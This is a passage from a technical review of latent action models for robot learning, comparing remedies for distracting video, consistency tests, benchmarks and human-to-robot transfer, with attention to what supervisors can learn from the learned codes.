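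Lee and colleagues tested the remedies on real robot recordings by training LAPA's latent action model from scratch. In the table, an error of 1 is about as bad as always guessing the average movement. A positive leakage score means the prediction looked more like the swapped-in robot than the original one.

| Training | Error in recovering the arm's translation | Leakage score (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
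| Standard | 0.42 | +0.69 |
| With recorded commands | 0.12 | −3.95 |
| With paired scenes | 0.36 | −3.18 |
| With DINOv2 features | 0.32 | −3.36 |

All three remedies stopped the model from reproducing the wrong robot, but only recorded commands made the arm's movement easy to recover. No model recovered the wrist's rotation or the gripper's opening better than guessing the average, so the researchers left both out of the scores. The training runs were small, and larger ones might do better. Still, a code can pass the leakage test without indicating whether the robot is letting go of something.

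On the simulated cheetah with changing colours and camera positions, the remedies raised performance from 0.05 to between 0.15 and 0.18, which is still poor.

### What the remedies need

*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of several remedies on the same tasks. Its own method, MaskLAM, uses a pretrained segmentation model to outline the agent in every frame and counts prediction errors only inside the outline, so the background has no direct influence on the code. The researchers tested it on the four bodies of the Distracting Control Suite and on ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, another simulated benchmark, with video playing in the background. Every method had 128,000 labelled steps for its decoder. Scores are relative to the expert, and training time is for one run on one Control Suite task.

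| Method | Extra information while learning codes | Control Suite | Meta-World | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | none | 0.08 | 0.64 | 6 hours |
| LAOM with labels | recorded commands | 0.57 | 0.78 | 23 hours |
| LAOF | outlines and estimated pixel motion | 0.09 | 0.58 | 11 hours |
| LAPO-Slots | division of the scene into objects | 0.05 | 0.83 | 38 hours |
| MaskLAM | automatic outlines of the agent | 0.36 | 0.83 | 11 hours |

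Action labels worked best on the Control Suite, while MaskLAM and LAPO-Slots did slightly better on Meta-World. MaskLAM is a good option when no action labels are available. Someone has to draw a box around the agent in the first frame, but the outlines don't have to be exact. On the Control Suite, MaskLAM's codes scored about as well on the probe as LAOM's, but the finished agent performed much worse. Fechner and colleagues suspect that supervised codes hold up better when an agent's own small errors lead it into unfamiliar situations. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave.

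Counting errors only on the agent's body also affects what a supervisor can learn from the code. The loss doesn't reward the forward model for predicting what happens to a cup that the arm touches. MaskLAM's inverse model can still use the whole image, and Fechner and colleagues found that it attended to the ground under the cheetah's feet. But nothing in the loss requires the code to distinguish an arm that brushes past a glass from one that knocks it over, and they didn't test whether it does.

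*Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues, 2025) introduces LAPO-Slots. A pretrained model divides each frame into slots, ideally one for each object, and the latent action model learns only from the slots that matter for control. Choosing those slots takes a small labelled set. The number of slots is set before training, and too few can merge objects while too many can split one. Klepach and colleagues found that the method closed about half the gap between distracting and clean video on both benchmarks. Fechner and colleagues confirmed a clear gain on Meta-World, but on the Control Suite the method did worse than plain LAPO in their tests. They had adapted it to their own data, so their settings may explain the disagreement, and the gain on the Control Suite is uncertain.

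Filtering can also remove change that matters for safety. A person walking into the arm's path is an exogenous change, so a perfect code for the arm's action would contain nothing about them. A supervisor therefore needs to watch the camera image for people as well as monitor the code.

Several synchronised cameras can supply the paired recordings that the swapping remedy needs. *MVP-LAM* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) infers a code from one camera's view and uses it to predict the next frame from another, which discourages codes that describe how the picture shifts in one particular view. It used 312,000 trajectories, mostly of robots, with some human video from several angles. Most internet video has only one view, so the method can't use it in this way. In the linear example, a second camera also wouldn't remove a passer-by from the code if both cameras can see them, because the passer-by's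 movement helps predict both views. MVP-LAM nevertheless held up against moving backgrounds in its developers' tests, perhaps because it learns from DINOv2 features.

When the video comes from a robot, the robot's joint states and commands can be used to correct the codes, as in villa-X. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of predicting these signals by training a version without that prediction, using a small amount of robot data and a large collection of human video. On a simulated WidowX arm, average success was 40.8% with the prediction and 32.3% without it. A policy with no latent actions reached 33.1%, so the uncorrected codes did not help on that arm. On a simulated Google robot, the prediction made little difference (44.9% against 43.8%), but success fell to 26.3% without latent actions. Joint readings also register a closing gripper, which codes learned from pixels tend to neglect.

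### When the camera is on the person's head

Video from a head-mounted camera is harder to correct because the wearer causes both kinds of change. A cup moves across the picture when the wearer's hand pushes it, and also when the wearer turns their head. An outline of the cup doesn't distinguish the two, since it moves in both cases. For a robot with a fixed camera, the head turn is exogenous even though the wearer did it on purpose.

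Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EgoLAM*, deal with this by measuring both movements during training. The code has to predict how far each wrist moved and turned, measured relative to the head's position in the earlier frame, so a head turn with still hands gives a target near zero. The forward model receives the measured head motion, n, separately:

predicted scene = FDM(present scene, z, n)

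It can then account for the shift in the picture without the code. Another small network tries to recover the head motion from the code, and training adjusts the code to make that harder. Training requires recordings with tracked hands and heads, but the trained model infers a code from two ordinary frames.

Ding and colleagues trained EgoLAM and seven other models on the same roughly 1,060 hours of video and tested how well a small network could recover wrist motion from each model's codes. The table also gives the response to a warp. For this test, they paired a frame with a copy that they had slightly rotated, shifted or otherwise distorted, as if the camera had moved. A response of 1 means the warp changed the code as much as a typical real movement did.

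| Model | Recognises the human action | Wrist motion explained (R²) | Response to a warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAOM | 70.6% | 0.06 | 1.13 |
| LAPA | 61.0% | 0.11 | 1.29 |
| GeoLAM | 70.7% | 0.43 | 1.10 |
| EgoLAM | 71.8% | 0.53 | 0.77 |

LAOM recognised the type of action almost as well as EgoLAM did, but its codes contained very little about how the wrists moved. A supervisor could correctly describe such a code as "lifting a cup" and still not know which hand was lifting or how far. GeoLAM learns from a separate model of three-dimensional geometry. For LAOM, LAPA and GeoLAM, warping a picture in which nothing had moved changed the code more than real movement typically did. EgoLAM did better, but the warp still changed its codes about three quarters as much as real movement did, and its codes left almost half of the variation in wrist motion unexplained.

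Removing either part of the correction reduced the explained share of wrist motion. It fell from 0.56 to 0.35 without the wrist target in a paired test, and from 0.53 to 0.22 without the measured head motion.

Real head turns were harder to test. Ding and colleagues wanted pairs of clips with the same hand motion and the same change in head position, differing only in how the head turned, but they found none. They instead matched one wrist at a time, which gave 40 pairs. For small turns, the wrist position error was 2.7 cm for EgoLAM and 2.8 cm for LAPA. For large turns, it was 5.5 cm and 9.6 cm. The head also moved further in the clips with large turns, so turning may not be the only cause. EgoLAM had no clear advantage in recovering the wrist's rotation.

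Policies pretrained on EgoLAM's codes and then trained on robot demonstrations succeeded in 79.4% of simulated LIBERO trials, compared with 50.7% for policies trained on the demonstrations alone. On two of the tasks, a policy trained to predict only the wrist motion decoded from the code succeeded in 76.7% of trials, against 67.7% for one trained to predict the whole code. This is encouraging for oversight, though it covers only two tasks. Wrist motion takes 12 numbers with physical meanings, which a person can check much more easily than a code of 128 numbers.

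### A push and a slip

A code could describe exactly what the agent changed in the picture and still omit something a supervisor needs. Force is the clearest case, since a gentle press and a hard one can produce the same two frames. Segmentation and extra cameras don't help, because no camera records the difference. Joint positions may barely differ either. A force sensor would distinguish the presses, but human video doesn't come with force readings. A short pair of frames can also miss delayed effects, which LAPO's policy reproduces too late.

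The frames also don't determine what the agent intended. Suppose two people operate a robot arm to clear a table. One pushes a mug 5 cm to the left to make room for a plate. The other is told to pick up the mug, but the arm's fingers slip off the handle and push the mug 5 cm to the left. If the two clips have the same frames before and after the movement, they get the same code.

A person who has labelled this code "push left" would describe both movements correctly but be wrong about what the second operator was trying to do. The slip can also affect training, because the latent policy learns to reproduce the code paired with each image and instruction, so the slip becomes an example of how to pick up a mug.

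Recorded commands would help only in part. The log of the slip might include a command to close the gripper, while the log of the push wouldn't. But if the frames are identical, a code trained to predict the command still can't distinguish the two cases. Earlier frames would be more useful, because they show the hand reaching for the handle.

Even a complete log of commands doesn't establish what the operator intended. An operator who moves the arm 5 cm to the left without noticing the mug may send exactly the same commands as one who means to push it. Their next actions usually differ. After a slip, the operator reaches for the mug again, and after a deliberate push, the operator puts down the plate. A supervisor would learn more about the operator's aim from the next few seconds than from the code.

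## Scrambled video: can codes be certified without action labels?

Recorded commands give the best evidence of what a code contains, but most video doesn't come with them. Several research groups report an arithmetic test that needs only video, which could let an auditor check a model on any footage. If codes describe movement, the code for frame a to frame b plus the code for b to c should equal the code for a to c. The code for b to a should be the code for a to b with its sign reversed.

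Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ALAM*, trained a model to obey both rules. Its errors on them were 25 to 85 times smaller than those of a similar model trained without them, including over longer time spans than it had seen in training. In September 2026, Wen, Zhang and colleagues concluded from tests in *Algebraic Consistency Alone Does Not Certify Temporal Structure in Latent Action Models* that a low error is not evidence that codes have captured temporal structure, meaning the order of events, although some researchers treat it as such.

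### Why codes can add up without describing actions

Write z_ab for the code that the inverse model gives to the change from frame a to frame b. The additivity and reversibility errors are

E_add = ‖z_ac − (z_ab + z_bc)‖ / ‖z_ac‖

E_rev = ‖z_ba + z_ab‖ / ‖z_ab‖

Both are zero if the codes obey the rules exactly. The division matters because a model could otherwise lower its error just by making all its codes smaller. Tang and colleagues report the errors without this division, so their ratios may partly reflect the size of the codes. In an extreme case of this shrinking, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Additively Compositional Latent Actions for Embodied AI* that when they applied the additivity rule directly to the inverse model, all the codes tended to collapse to zero, which satisfies the rule perfectly.

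Now let φ be any feature of a frame, and let each code be the difference in that feature, z_ab = φ(b) − φ(a). Then

z_ab + z_bc = φ(b) − φ(a) + φ(c) − φ(b) = φ(c) − φ(a) = z_ac

z_ba = φ(a) − φ(b) = −z_ab

The feature could be the brightness of the room. If three frames have brightness 10, 14 and 11, the codes are +4 and −3, which add up to +1, the change from the first frame to the last. The codes would still add up if the frames were in a different order, or even if they came from different films.

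Ordinary training can push a model towards codes like these. In the simplest design, the forward model adds the decoded code to the features of the earlier frame, so it predicts well only if the decoded code is close to φ(b) − φ(a). Wen and colleagues prove that if every such prediction is within ε of the truth, the decoded codes break the additivity rule by at most 3ε and the reversal rule by at most 2ε. The proof does not depend on the order of the frames. It covers only this additive design, and it extends to the codes themselves only if the decoder is linear.

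Wei and colleagues argue that additivity keeps scene information out of the codes, which is correct for a fixed description of the scene. If every code in a kitchen contained the same description of the kitchen, the sum z_ab + z_bc would contain it twice and z_ac only once, so the rule forces it to zero. But the rule does not remove exogenous change such as a moving background, because that change is also additive. For example, a passer-by who walks two metres and then three has walked five.

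Their measurements also show that more additive codes do not always track movement better. On recordings of a Google robot, the length of a code correlated with how far the robot had moved at 0.49 for their model and at most 0.33 for three older ones. On LIBERO, which their model had not seen in training, the correlation was 0.65 for UniVLA and 0.28 for their model. Yet UniVLA's codes hardly added up, with a normalised error of 1.005 against 0.089 for their model.

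### Training on the wrong next frame

Wen and colleagues used video from five domains: kitchen instructions, assistance filmed from a head-mounted camera, assembly filmed from several angles, industrial assembly, and keyhole surgery. In each domain they compared an untrained model, one trained only to predict, and one trained both to predict and to satisfy the two rules (the constrained model).

They then scrambled the data by keeping the earlier frame of each pair and replacing the later one with another frame from the same recording, chosen so that the change was about as large as before. Between 72% and 99% of the replacements belonged to a different labelled action. They retrained every model from scratch on the scrambled pairs. If a low error meant that a model had learned which frames follow which, the error should have been high after this training.

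| Video | Prediction only, real pairs | Constrained, real pairs | Constrained, scrambled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen instructions | 0.084 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Head-mounted assistance | 0.054 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| Multi-view assembly | 0.100 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| Industrial assembly | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Keyhole surgery | 0.110 | 0.028 | 0.032 |

The table gives additivity errors, which are about 1 for an untrained model in every domain. In the kitchen videos, training on prediction alone reduced the error from about 1.04 to 0.084, and adding the constraint reduced it to 0.015, so prediction alone accounted for about 93% of the total reduction. Across the five domains and both errors, that share was between 83% and 97%.

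Scrambling raised the constrained model's additivity error by 9% to 37%. But in every domain, the constrained model trained on scrambled pairs still had a lower additivity error than the prediction-only model trained on real pairs. An auditor who saw only an error of 0.020 could not tell that the training data had been scrambled.

The 83–97% figure applies to the additive design. ALAM's forward model takes the earlier frame as an input and does not simply add the code to it. With that kind of forward model, the constraint cut the error 33-fold, from 0.768 with prediction alone to 0.023. In the additive design, it cut the error 3.9-fold, to 0.020. The size of the improvement therefore depends mainly on how badly the unconstrained design breaks the rules, which makes such ratios hard to compare across models. Tang and colleagues also measured their ratios against a trained model, so the 83–97%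 figure is not a reason to dismiss them. The scrambling result is more of a problem for them, because scrambling raised the constrained error of the ALAM-style design only from 0.023 to 0.025.

### What the error misses

Wen and colleagues built a toy world with one quantity that the agent controls and a nuisance quantity that it doesn't. They made one set of codes from differences in the controllable quantity and another from differences in the nuisance. Both sets had errors of essentially zero on both real and scrambled pairs. A probe recovered the action perfectly from the first set (R² of 1.00) but not at all from the second (0.00).

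They found a milder version of this on LIBERO, where they also gave the model some recorded commands during training, much as Nikulin and colleagues did with distracting video.

| How the codes were trained | Additivity error | Action recovered from the code (R²) | Success on LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.923 | 0.49 | 78.3% |
| With the constraint | 0.074 | 0.41 | 82.2% |
| With recorded commands | 0.985 | 0.50 | 82.1% |
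| With both | 0.007 | 0.22 | 81.9% |

Choosing the model with the best additivity score would have meant choosing the one whose codes contained the least recoverable information about the action.

The success rates are weaker evidence because the policies reused only the image-processing part of each model, and all of them did worse than a policy that started from random settings (87.0%). Scrambling made almost no difference on LIBERO-Goal. On LIBERO-Spatial, a second set of tasks, the constrained model did better after training on scrambled pairs (77.3% against 71.8%), which would be surprising if it needed the real order of events.

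The constraint may still be useful for training. On MetaWorld MT50, a set of 50 simulated tasks, Tang and colleagues' policy succeeded in 85.0% of trials with both rules, 70.7% with neither, and 71.6% or 74.1% with only one. The gain from using both rules is much larger than the gains Wen and colleagues found, but it comes from a different set-up, in which the policy generates codes and commands together. Tang and colleagues also didn't retrain on scrambled video, so the gain could come from smoother codes that are easier to predict.

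### The recommended checks and their limits

Wen and colleagues recommend comparing the constrained model's error with that of a trained model of the same design, not an untrained one. They also recommend retraining on scrambled pairs. If the constrained model trained on scrambled pairs still has a lower error than the ordinary model trained on real pairs, its low error can't be evidence that it learned the order of events.

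The paper's last recommendation is to train enough times from different random starts and report how many runs agree on the direction of an effect. In its own experiments on LIBERO-Goal, the constraint improved results by an average of 4 points over 13 runs. With only three runs, the reported result could have been anywhere from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 10.1. The paper's wider protocol includes a probe for the action, which needs action labels.

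Passing the scrambling check would show only that a model's score depends on which frame follows which. The codes could still describe a passer-by, whose movements also happen in order. Most outside auditors also lack the training data and computers needed to retrain a model. They can instead run a released model on scrambled pairs, but that is less informative. Wen and colleagues did this with LAPA, whose additivity error was 1.03 on real robot video and 1.02 on scrambled video.

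They also tried to repair the test by training a model to obey the rules on real pairs and break them on scrambled ones. The gap between the errors on real and scrambled pairs stayed at 0.04 or less unless prediction became much worse.

### LARY: testing codes against known actions

Nie, Chen and colleagues (2026) use labels instead in *LARY*, a benchmark of about 1.2 million short clips of people and robots, sorted into 151 kinds of action, and 595,000 recorded robot movements from 11 kinds of robot. In one test, a classifier has to name the action from a model's representation of the clip. In the other, a small network has to recover the path of the robot's hand. Because the labels come with the benchmark, an auditor could run it on a model trained entirely on unlabelled video.

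| Model | What it is | Actions named correctly | Error in the hand's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | general video model | 76.6% | 0.25 |
| DINOv3 | general image model | 68.7% | 0.19 |
| Wan2.2 | part of a video generator | 49.4% | 0.30 |
| LAPA-DINOv3 | latent action model on DINOv3 features | 49.2% | 0.60 |
| villa-X | latent action model for robots | 20.9% | 0.87 |
| LAPA | latent action model for robots | 20.2% | 0.97 |
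| UniVLA | latent action model for robots | 18.0% | 0.87 |

The general models did best, although nobody trained them to represent actions. Nie and colleagues conclude that robot developers should build on such models instead of learning action codes from limited robot data. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* gives this some support. Bu and colleagues trained a network to compress plain differences between the DINO features of two frames into codes, and the resulting policies averaged 72.8% success, against 73.3% for LAPO. The uncompressed differences obey both arithmetic rules by construction, as would differences in any other feature, so the rules can't explain why the DINO differences were useful.

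The gap in predicting the hand's path probably exaggerates the weakness of latent actions. The benchmark's target is the hand's absolute position, which is visible in a single frame. A good latent action should describe only the change between frames, so it would do badly on this test, while a general model that encodes the whole frame would do well. The gap in naming actions is stronger evidence of weakness. On 28 simple robot movements, such as "move up" or "close gripper", V-JEPA 2 reached 79.1% and LAPA 22.3%.

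V-JEPA 2's features are also of limited use for supervising an agent. They show that the information is in the video, but a policy doesn't pick from a short list of them, so a person has no individual choices to name or forbid.

### Using the whole codebook

Developers often report codebook use, the share of entries that a model ever selects, as a sign of healthy codes. Nie and colleagues varied the design of LAPA-DINOv3 with a codebook of 64 entries, and their results show that codebook use is a poor indicator of code quality.

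| Tokens per code | Numbers per token | Codebook used | Human actions named | Robot actions named | Error in the hand's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 1.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% | 0.79 |
| 49 | 256 | 100% | 70.2% | 64.0% | 0.83 |
| 64 | 256 | 79.7% | 71.4% | 64.7% | 0.72 |
| 49 | 32 | 3.1% | 60.9% | 57.7% | 0.87 |
| 49 | 512 | 1.6% | 71.3% | 65.0% | 0.80 |

A model that uses 1.6% of a 64-entry codebook uses a single entry. It gives every movement the same code, so a supervisor reading the codes would learn nothing. Yet two such models named actions about as well as the model that used its whole codebook, probably because the benchmark tests the numbers a model produces before rounding them to codebook entries. Nie and colleagues chose this to keep as much information as possible, but it means that a model with useless codes can get a good LARY score. An auditor of an agent that acts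 through discrete codes should run the same tests on the codes after rounding.

Nie and colleagues treat low codebook use as a collapse to avoid, and it is one for a supervisor too. But full use doesn't show that the codes describe the robot's actions, because every entry could record something else. If a codebook's eight entries recorded eight equally common positions of a person in the background, the model would use 100% of its codebook without encoding anything about the robot.

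### Predicting the next frame well

Prediction accuracy has better evidence behind it. Bu and colleagues checked which cheap measurements of a latent action model agreed with the success of the robot policies built on it. One of the better ones was the gain over simply copying the earlier frame:

gain = (error from copying − error of the prediction) / error from copying

This gain and a similar one based on image structure tracked success more consistently than probes for the recorded commands did. They recommend all these measurements only for rough screening between models with codes of the same length. Their probes were trained for only 50 steps, so better-trained ones might have predicted success better.

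The result probably depends on the benchmarks, where little moves apart from the robot and the things it touches. In the two-number example from distracting video, the action has variance 1 and the background has variance 4. Copying the earlier frame gives an error of 5. A code that holds the background reduces the error to 1, a gain of 80%, while one that holds the action reduces it only to 4, a gain of 20%. Choosing the code with the larger gain would therefore select the one with no information about the action.

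Another problem is that the earlier frame alone can reveal whether the gripper is touching an object and which stage the task has reached, which makes the next movement easier to guess (*Beyond Prediction Gain*, 2026). A code that merely repeats those cues can improve predictions without adding information about the action. The paper proposes counting only the support a code gives beyond the current state and a plausible non-action control. *UniLAP* (2026) uses a simpler baseline, a probe on randomly mixed image features, and its codes scored far above it.

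Good prediction gives one useful guarantee. The forward model makes the same prediction for any two transitions that start from the same frame and share a code. Ki and colleagues note that if this prediction is accurate for both, the two outcomes must look alike. But even when the measured error is small, the outcomes may differ in the few pixels that show whether the gripper is closed.

### What an auditor can learn from video alone

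An auditor with only video can find many good reasons to reject a model, such as a codebook with only one entry in use, a forward model that predicts equally well with random codes, or a code that changes when the camera moves. Finding none of these faults is much weaker evidence that the codes describe the agent's actions.

Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, proves that, in general, video from a single source of behaviour isn't enough to recover the actions. He gives the example of a video of a television that keeps changing channel. The set may be broken, or someone out of shot may have a remote control. Both would produce the same video, so no test on the video can tell them apart.

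Knowing who is in each video can help separate people's actions from other changes. If a television changes channel equally often whoever is watching, the fault is probably in the television, but if it changes more often for some viewers, they are probably using the remote. Schur proves that with enough different demonstrators, the hidden actions can be worked out except for their names, and a few labelled examples then supply the names. His proof assumes that the demonstrator affects the next frame only through the action. Internet video often breaks this assumption, because people film in their own kitchens with their own cameras.

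*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) gives conditions under which prediction alone is enough to make each discrete code stand for one action in every situation. The main conditions are that the world is deterministic, that different actions always have visibly different effects, and that the demonstrator uses each action across one connected range of situations that overlaps with the range for every other action. The second condition fails when two actions look the same on video, as a gentle press and a hard one do. An auditor can't confirm from video that this never happens, because that requires knowing which actions people took.

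Labelled recordings would let the auditor match codes to commands and measure how often the match holds, but only for what the demonstrators did. To find out what the robot does with a code in a situation nobody recorded, someone has to run the code from several starting positions and compare the results with the forward model's predictions. Codes that might be dangerous have to be run in a simulator or on a fenced-off arm, and a simulator may be wrong about contact and force.

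## Human video on robot bodies: what carries over and what breaks

Running a code on a robot shows what it does on that robot. But latent action models learn largely from video of people, and developers want to use the same codes on many robots. A supervisor therefore also needs to know whether a code's description still holds on a different body.

### What a hand and a gripper share

Suppose a person pushes a mug 5 cm to the left, and a two-finger gripper then does the same. The change in each video has a part that belongs to the mug, u, and a part that belongs to the body, b:

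change in the human video = u + b_hand

change in the robot video = u + b_gripper

In the linear model of distracting video, the code is a matrix D times the change between frames, so the two codes differ by D(b_hand − b_gripper). They agree if D discards how each body looks as it moves. A short code encourages this, because the earlier frame already shows which body is present. But this effect is weak because a hand often covers more of the picture than a mug does, and the code may mostly describe the hand.

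Even a code that describes the mug perfectly leaves out differences between bodies. A human hand can wrap around a handle that a two-fingered gripper can only pinch, and a camera doesn't record how hard either one squeezes. A person can lean across the table to reach the mug, but a robot bolted to the table may be unable to reach it. People also move faster than many robot arms, so a movement that fits between two frames of human video may take the robot several steps.

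Researchers demonstrate transfer in several ways, which support different conclusions. Giving the forward model a code from one body and an image of another shows what the model predicts, which may differ from what would happen. Probing the codes shows only what information they contain. In open-loop replay, the robot executes a decoded sequence of codes without reacting to its camera, which tests the decoder but not the policy. In closed-loop execution, a policy keeps choosing actions based on live images, which tests whether the robot can finish a task. Finishing the task still doesn't show that each code had the effect its label describes.

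### Predicted pictures and probes

Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues (*Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions*, 2026) trained a model on recordings of people, a two-armed humanoid and a single Franka arm. They inferred a code from a clip of the humanoid moving its right gripper, then gave the forward model that code and a picture of a person. In the generated video, the person's right hand moved right and up, as the gripper had. Transfer from a person to the robot also worked in their examples.

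The model learned from recorded motion as well as pixels, and without the motion data its generated videos contained duplicated hands and floating objects. The codes also grouped by camera position. Clips of people and of the humanoid, both filmed from the head, formed one group, while clips of the Franka arm, filmed from the side, formed another. Huang and colleagues suspect that such codes mostly describe how the picture looks. Their robot tests, all in simulation, leave this unresolved because the model in those tests received codes computed from the robot's own commands. The model helped choose among movements that another policy proposed. On a hard pick-and-place task with robot hands, this approach succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 17% for averaging the proposals.

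In *WLA³*, which describes a different system from WALA, Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured how well latent action codes carry over between human and robot bodies. They chose twelve kinds of action that appear in both human and robot video and trained a linear probe to identify the action from the code. The probe was right 48.4% of the time when trained and tested on the same kind of body, but averaged 21.0% when trained on humans and tested on robots, or the reverse. The corresponding figures for LAPA's codes were 19.8% and 14.3%. Guessing would give about 8% if the classes were equally common, so roughly a third of the probe's advantage over guessing survived the change of body with WLA³'s codes. O2LaF's codes, learned from human hands, also left most of a humanoid's wrist movement unexplained.

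Human video can be useful for training. On a real robot that had to put an eraser on a shelf, the policy in *WLA³* succeeded in 75% of trials when trained on all its robot demonstrations and 40% when trained on a twentieth of them. Adding human demonstrations of the task to that twentieth raised success to 60%. The policy generates codes and commands together, but the robot executes only the commands. This closed-loop gain therefore shows that codes from human video make good training targets, but it doesn't show what any individual code does.

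### Two robots that swap tasks

A robot's success on a task from human video is hard to interpret when the body, the task and the scene all change together. *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (Alvarez, Caballero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that changed fewer things at once by using two simulated two-armed robots. An Aloha robot demonstrated three tasks, including clicking a bell, and a pair of Franka arms demonstrated three others, including turning a switch. The researchers trained one policy on all the recordings to choose latent action codes, and each robot had its own decoder. They then tested each robot in closed loop on the tasks that only the other had demonstrated.

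Their method uses recorded commands without asking the code to reproduce them. For every pair of clips i and j, it compares the similarity of the codes with the similarity s of the recorded movements:

L_sim = sum over pairs of (cos(z_i, z_j) − s_ij)²

If two pushes have a movement similarity of 0.9, training pulls the cosine between their codes towards 0.9. The code doesn't need to contain joint angles, which mean different things on different arms. The table gives success rates, each from 300 trials.

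| What the policy learned to predict | Robot's own tasks | The other robot's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Joint commands | 53.7% | 24.0% |
| Codes learned without commands | 62.7% | 36.0% |
| Codes that must also predict joint commands | 65.7% | 34.0% |
| Codes matched on joint movement, within each robot | 66.0% | 46.0% |
| Codes matched on gripper movement, within each robot | 70.3% | 53.0% |
| Codes matched on gripper movement, across both robots | 69.3% | 61.3% |
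| The same, with wrist cameras added | 71.3% | 46.0% |

Predicting the command was the best remedy for moving backgrounds in several earlier experiments. Here it helped slightly on each robot's own tasks but did not help on the other robot's tasks. The two-point drop is too small to mean much, but the twelve-point gap between predicting commands and matching similarities is harder to dismiss. A label that fixes a code's meaning on one body may do little to fix its meaning on another.

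Alvarez and colleagues also tested whether the codes reveal which robot made the movement. A small classifier identified the robot 100% of the time for every set of codes, whether the set transferred well or badly. Body identity therefore can't explain the differences in transfer. Each task came from only one robot, so the classifier may have been recognising the task rather than the body. It still identified the robot 77.9% of the time from the gripper movements alone, in a format that both robots share.

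Their last experiment shows how much results can differ between kinds of test. They fitted a new decoder to recordings from a third robot, with two UR5 arms, that was not used in training, and left the codes and the policy unchanged. The decoder's error was 0.008, worse than the 0.003 to 0.004 for the two robots used in training but about half the error of the system that had to predict joint commands. In open-loop replay, the UR5 robot clicked the bell in two of three attempts and the alarm clock in one of three, one success fewer on each than the training robots. In closed loop, it failed all 300 trials.

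The most likely cause is that the policy never trained on images of this robot, though the experiment doesn't isolate that factor. The result means that a code could keep its meaning on a new body while the policy chooses codes badly there, and a supervisor would not catch this by checking the dictionary.

### From a human hand to a real arm

Hausdörfer, Minzenmay and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos*, tested transfer from people to a physical robot arm in 850 closed-loop trials. Their inverse model receives pictures from two fixed cameras at once, because a single camera captures movement across the picture well but movement towards or away from the lens badly. In a probe on the real recordings, adding the second camera raised the share of movement explained in one such direction from 0.45 to 0.88.

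For each of six new tasks, people recorded 50 demonstrations with their own hands. The robot's training included 600 robot demonstrations of other tasks but none of these six, and it succeeded about 20% of the time. In the comparison that varied the amount of robot data, success with no robot demonstrations of the task was 26% with human video and 6% without the video. Five robot demonstrations per task raised these rates to 42% and 23%.

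Success averaged 51% when the place to put an object was new, 34% when the object was new, and 16% when the movement was new. Human video cut the share of trials with a wrong plan, such as gripping far from the object, from 52% to 23%. Missed grips made up about half of the remaining failures. Human video mostly helped the robot learn where to go, but the robot still had to learn how to grip objects from its own demonstrations.

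Better codes might not fix grasping. In simulation, Hausdörfer and colleagues replaced the learned codes with "oracle" codes, computed by summing the true commands over each short stretch of movement. This reduced failures overall but did not improve grasping. Like any summary over several frames, the oracle codes discard timing, which may be the detail that grasping needs.

Recorded commands again tied the codes to one body. When the researchers used commands from the target robot while learning codes, a probe explained 0.74 of the movement on that robot and 0.57 on the others. Success rose by 5.0 points on tasks that the target robot had demonstrated and fell by 1.4 points on tasks it had not. The second camera, which needs no commands, raised success on the undemonstrated tasks by 15.1 points. Extra cameras don't always help, though. Alvarez and colleagues' robots did 15 points worse on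 swapped tasks with wrist cameras, possibly because a wrist camera mostly shows the gripper.

Probe scores tracked large differences reasonably well in this study, correlating with closed-loop success at 0.83 across 18 combinations of model and benchmark. But when two models' scores were within 0.05 of each other, the probe ranked them correctly only 59% of the time, little better than chance.

### Bringing the two sets of codes together

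Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs*, asked whether a robot could learn a whole skill from people. Their robot had 300 demonstrations of picking up and putting down objects. People supplied 50 demonstrations of opening an air fryer and 50 of closing it, neither of which the robot had ever done.

The codes in their system, H2RB, compress hand movements that software reconstructs from the video, not pairs of frames. One encoder turns human and robot movements into codes, and two decoders, one for each source, turn codes back into wrist and finger positions. The researchers measured the gap between the two sets of codes as

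gap = ‖μ_H − μ_R‖ / s

where μ_H and μ_R are the average human and robot codes and s is the typical spread. An extra loss that pulls the averages together reduced the gap from 3.81 to 1.53, and the skill score rose from 49.7 to 62.7. Without codes, the score was zero.

The score gives partial credit: 0.3 for reaching the handle, 0.6 for grasping it, 0.8 for getting halfway and 1 for finishing. The robot reached the handle in all 30 trials, grasped it in 20 and finished in 9. A policy trained on 100 robot demonstrations of the same two skills scored 65.3, so human video came close to replacing those demonstrations on this measure. However, 30 trials of one trained policy are too few to estimate the gap precisely.

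A smaller gap is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the gap compares only averages. Suppose the human code for "open" is +1 and for "close" is −1, while the robot's codes are reversed. If both movements are equally common, both averages are zero and so is the gap, even though every code means the opposite on the other body. H2RB's shared encoder should prevent this reversal, since it gives identical movements identical codes, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that their losses don't guarantee a correct match between individual human and robot movements.

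One comparison policy used a common format for human and robot movements, but not the codes or the step that aligns the images. At the air fryer, it repeated the pick-and-place motion it had learned from robot data, never reached the handle, and scored zero on both skills. A policy trained only on human demonstrations attempted the right interaction but failed near contact because the wrist and fingers were in the wrong position. The first policy's return to a familiar motion is worrying for supervision, because a robot told to open a door could confidently perform a motion from a different task.

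H2RB also carried over the speed of human movement. On successful trials, the wrist moved at 7.36 cm per second, compared with 2.52 for the policy trained on robot demonstrations of the same skills. Both are slow, but the same arm has about 8.5 times the kinetic energy at 2.9 times the speed, so moving at a speed natural to people can make a collision more severe.

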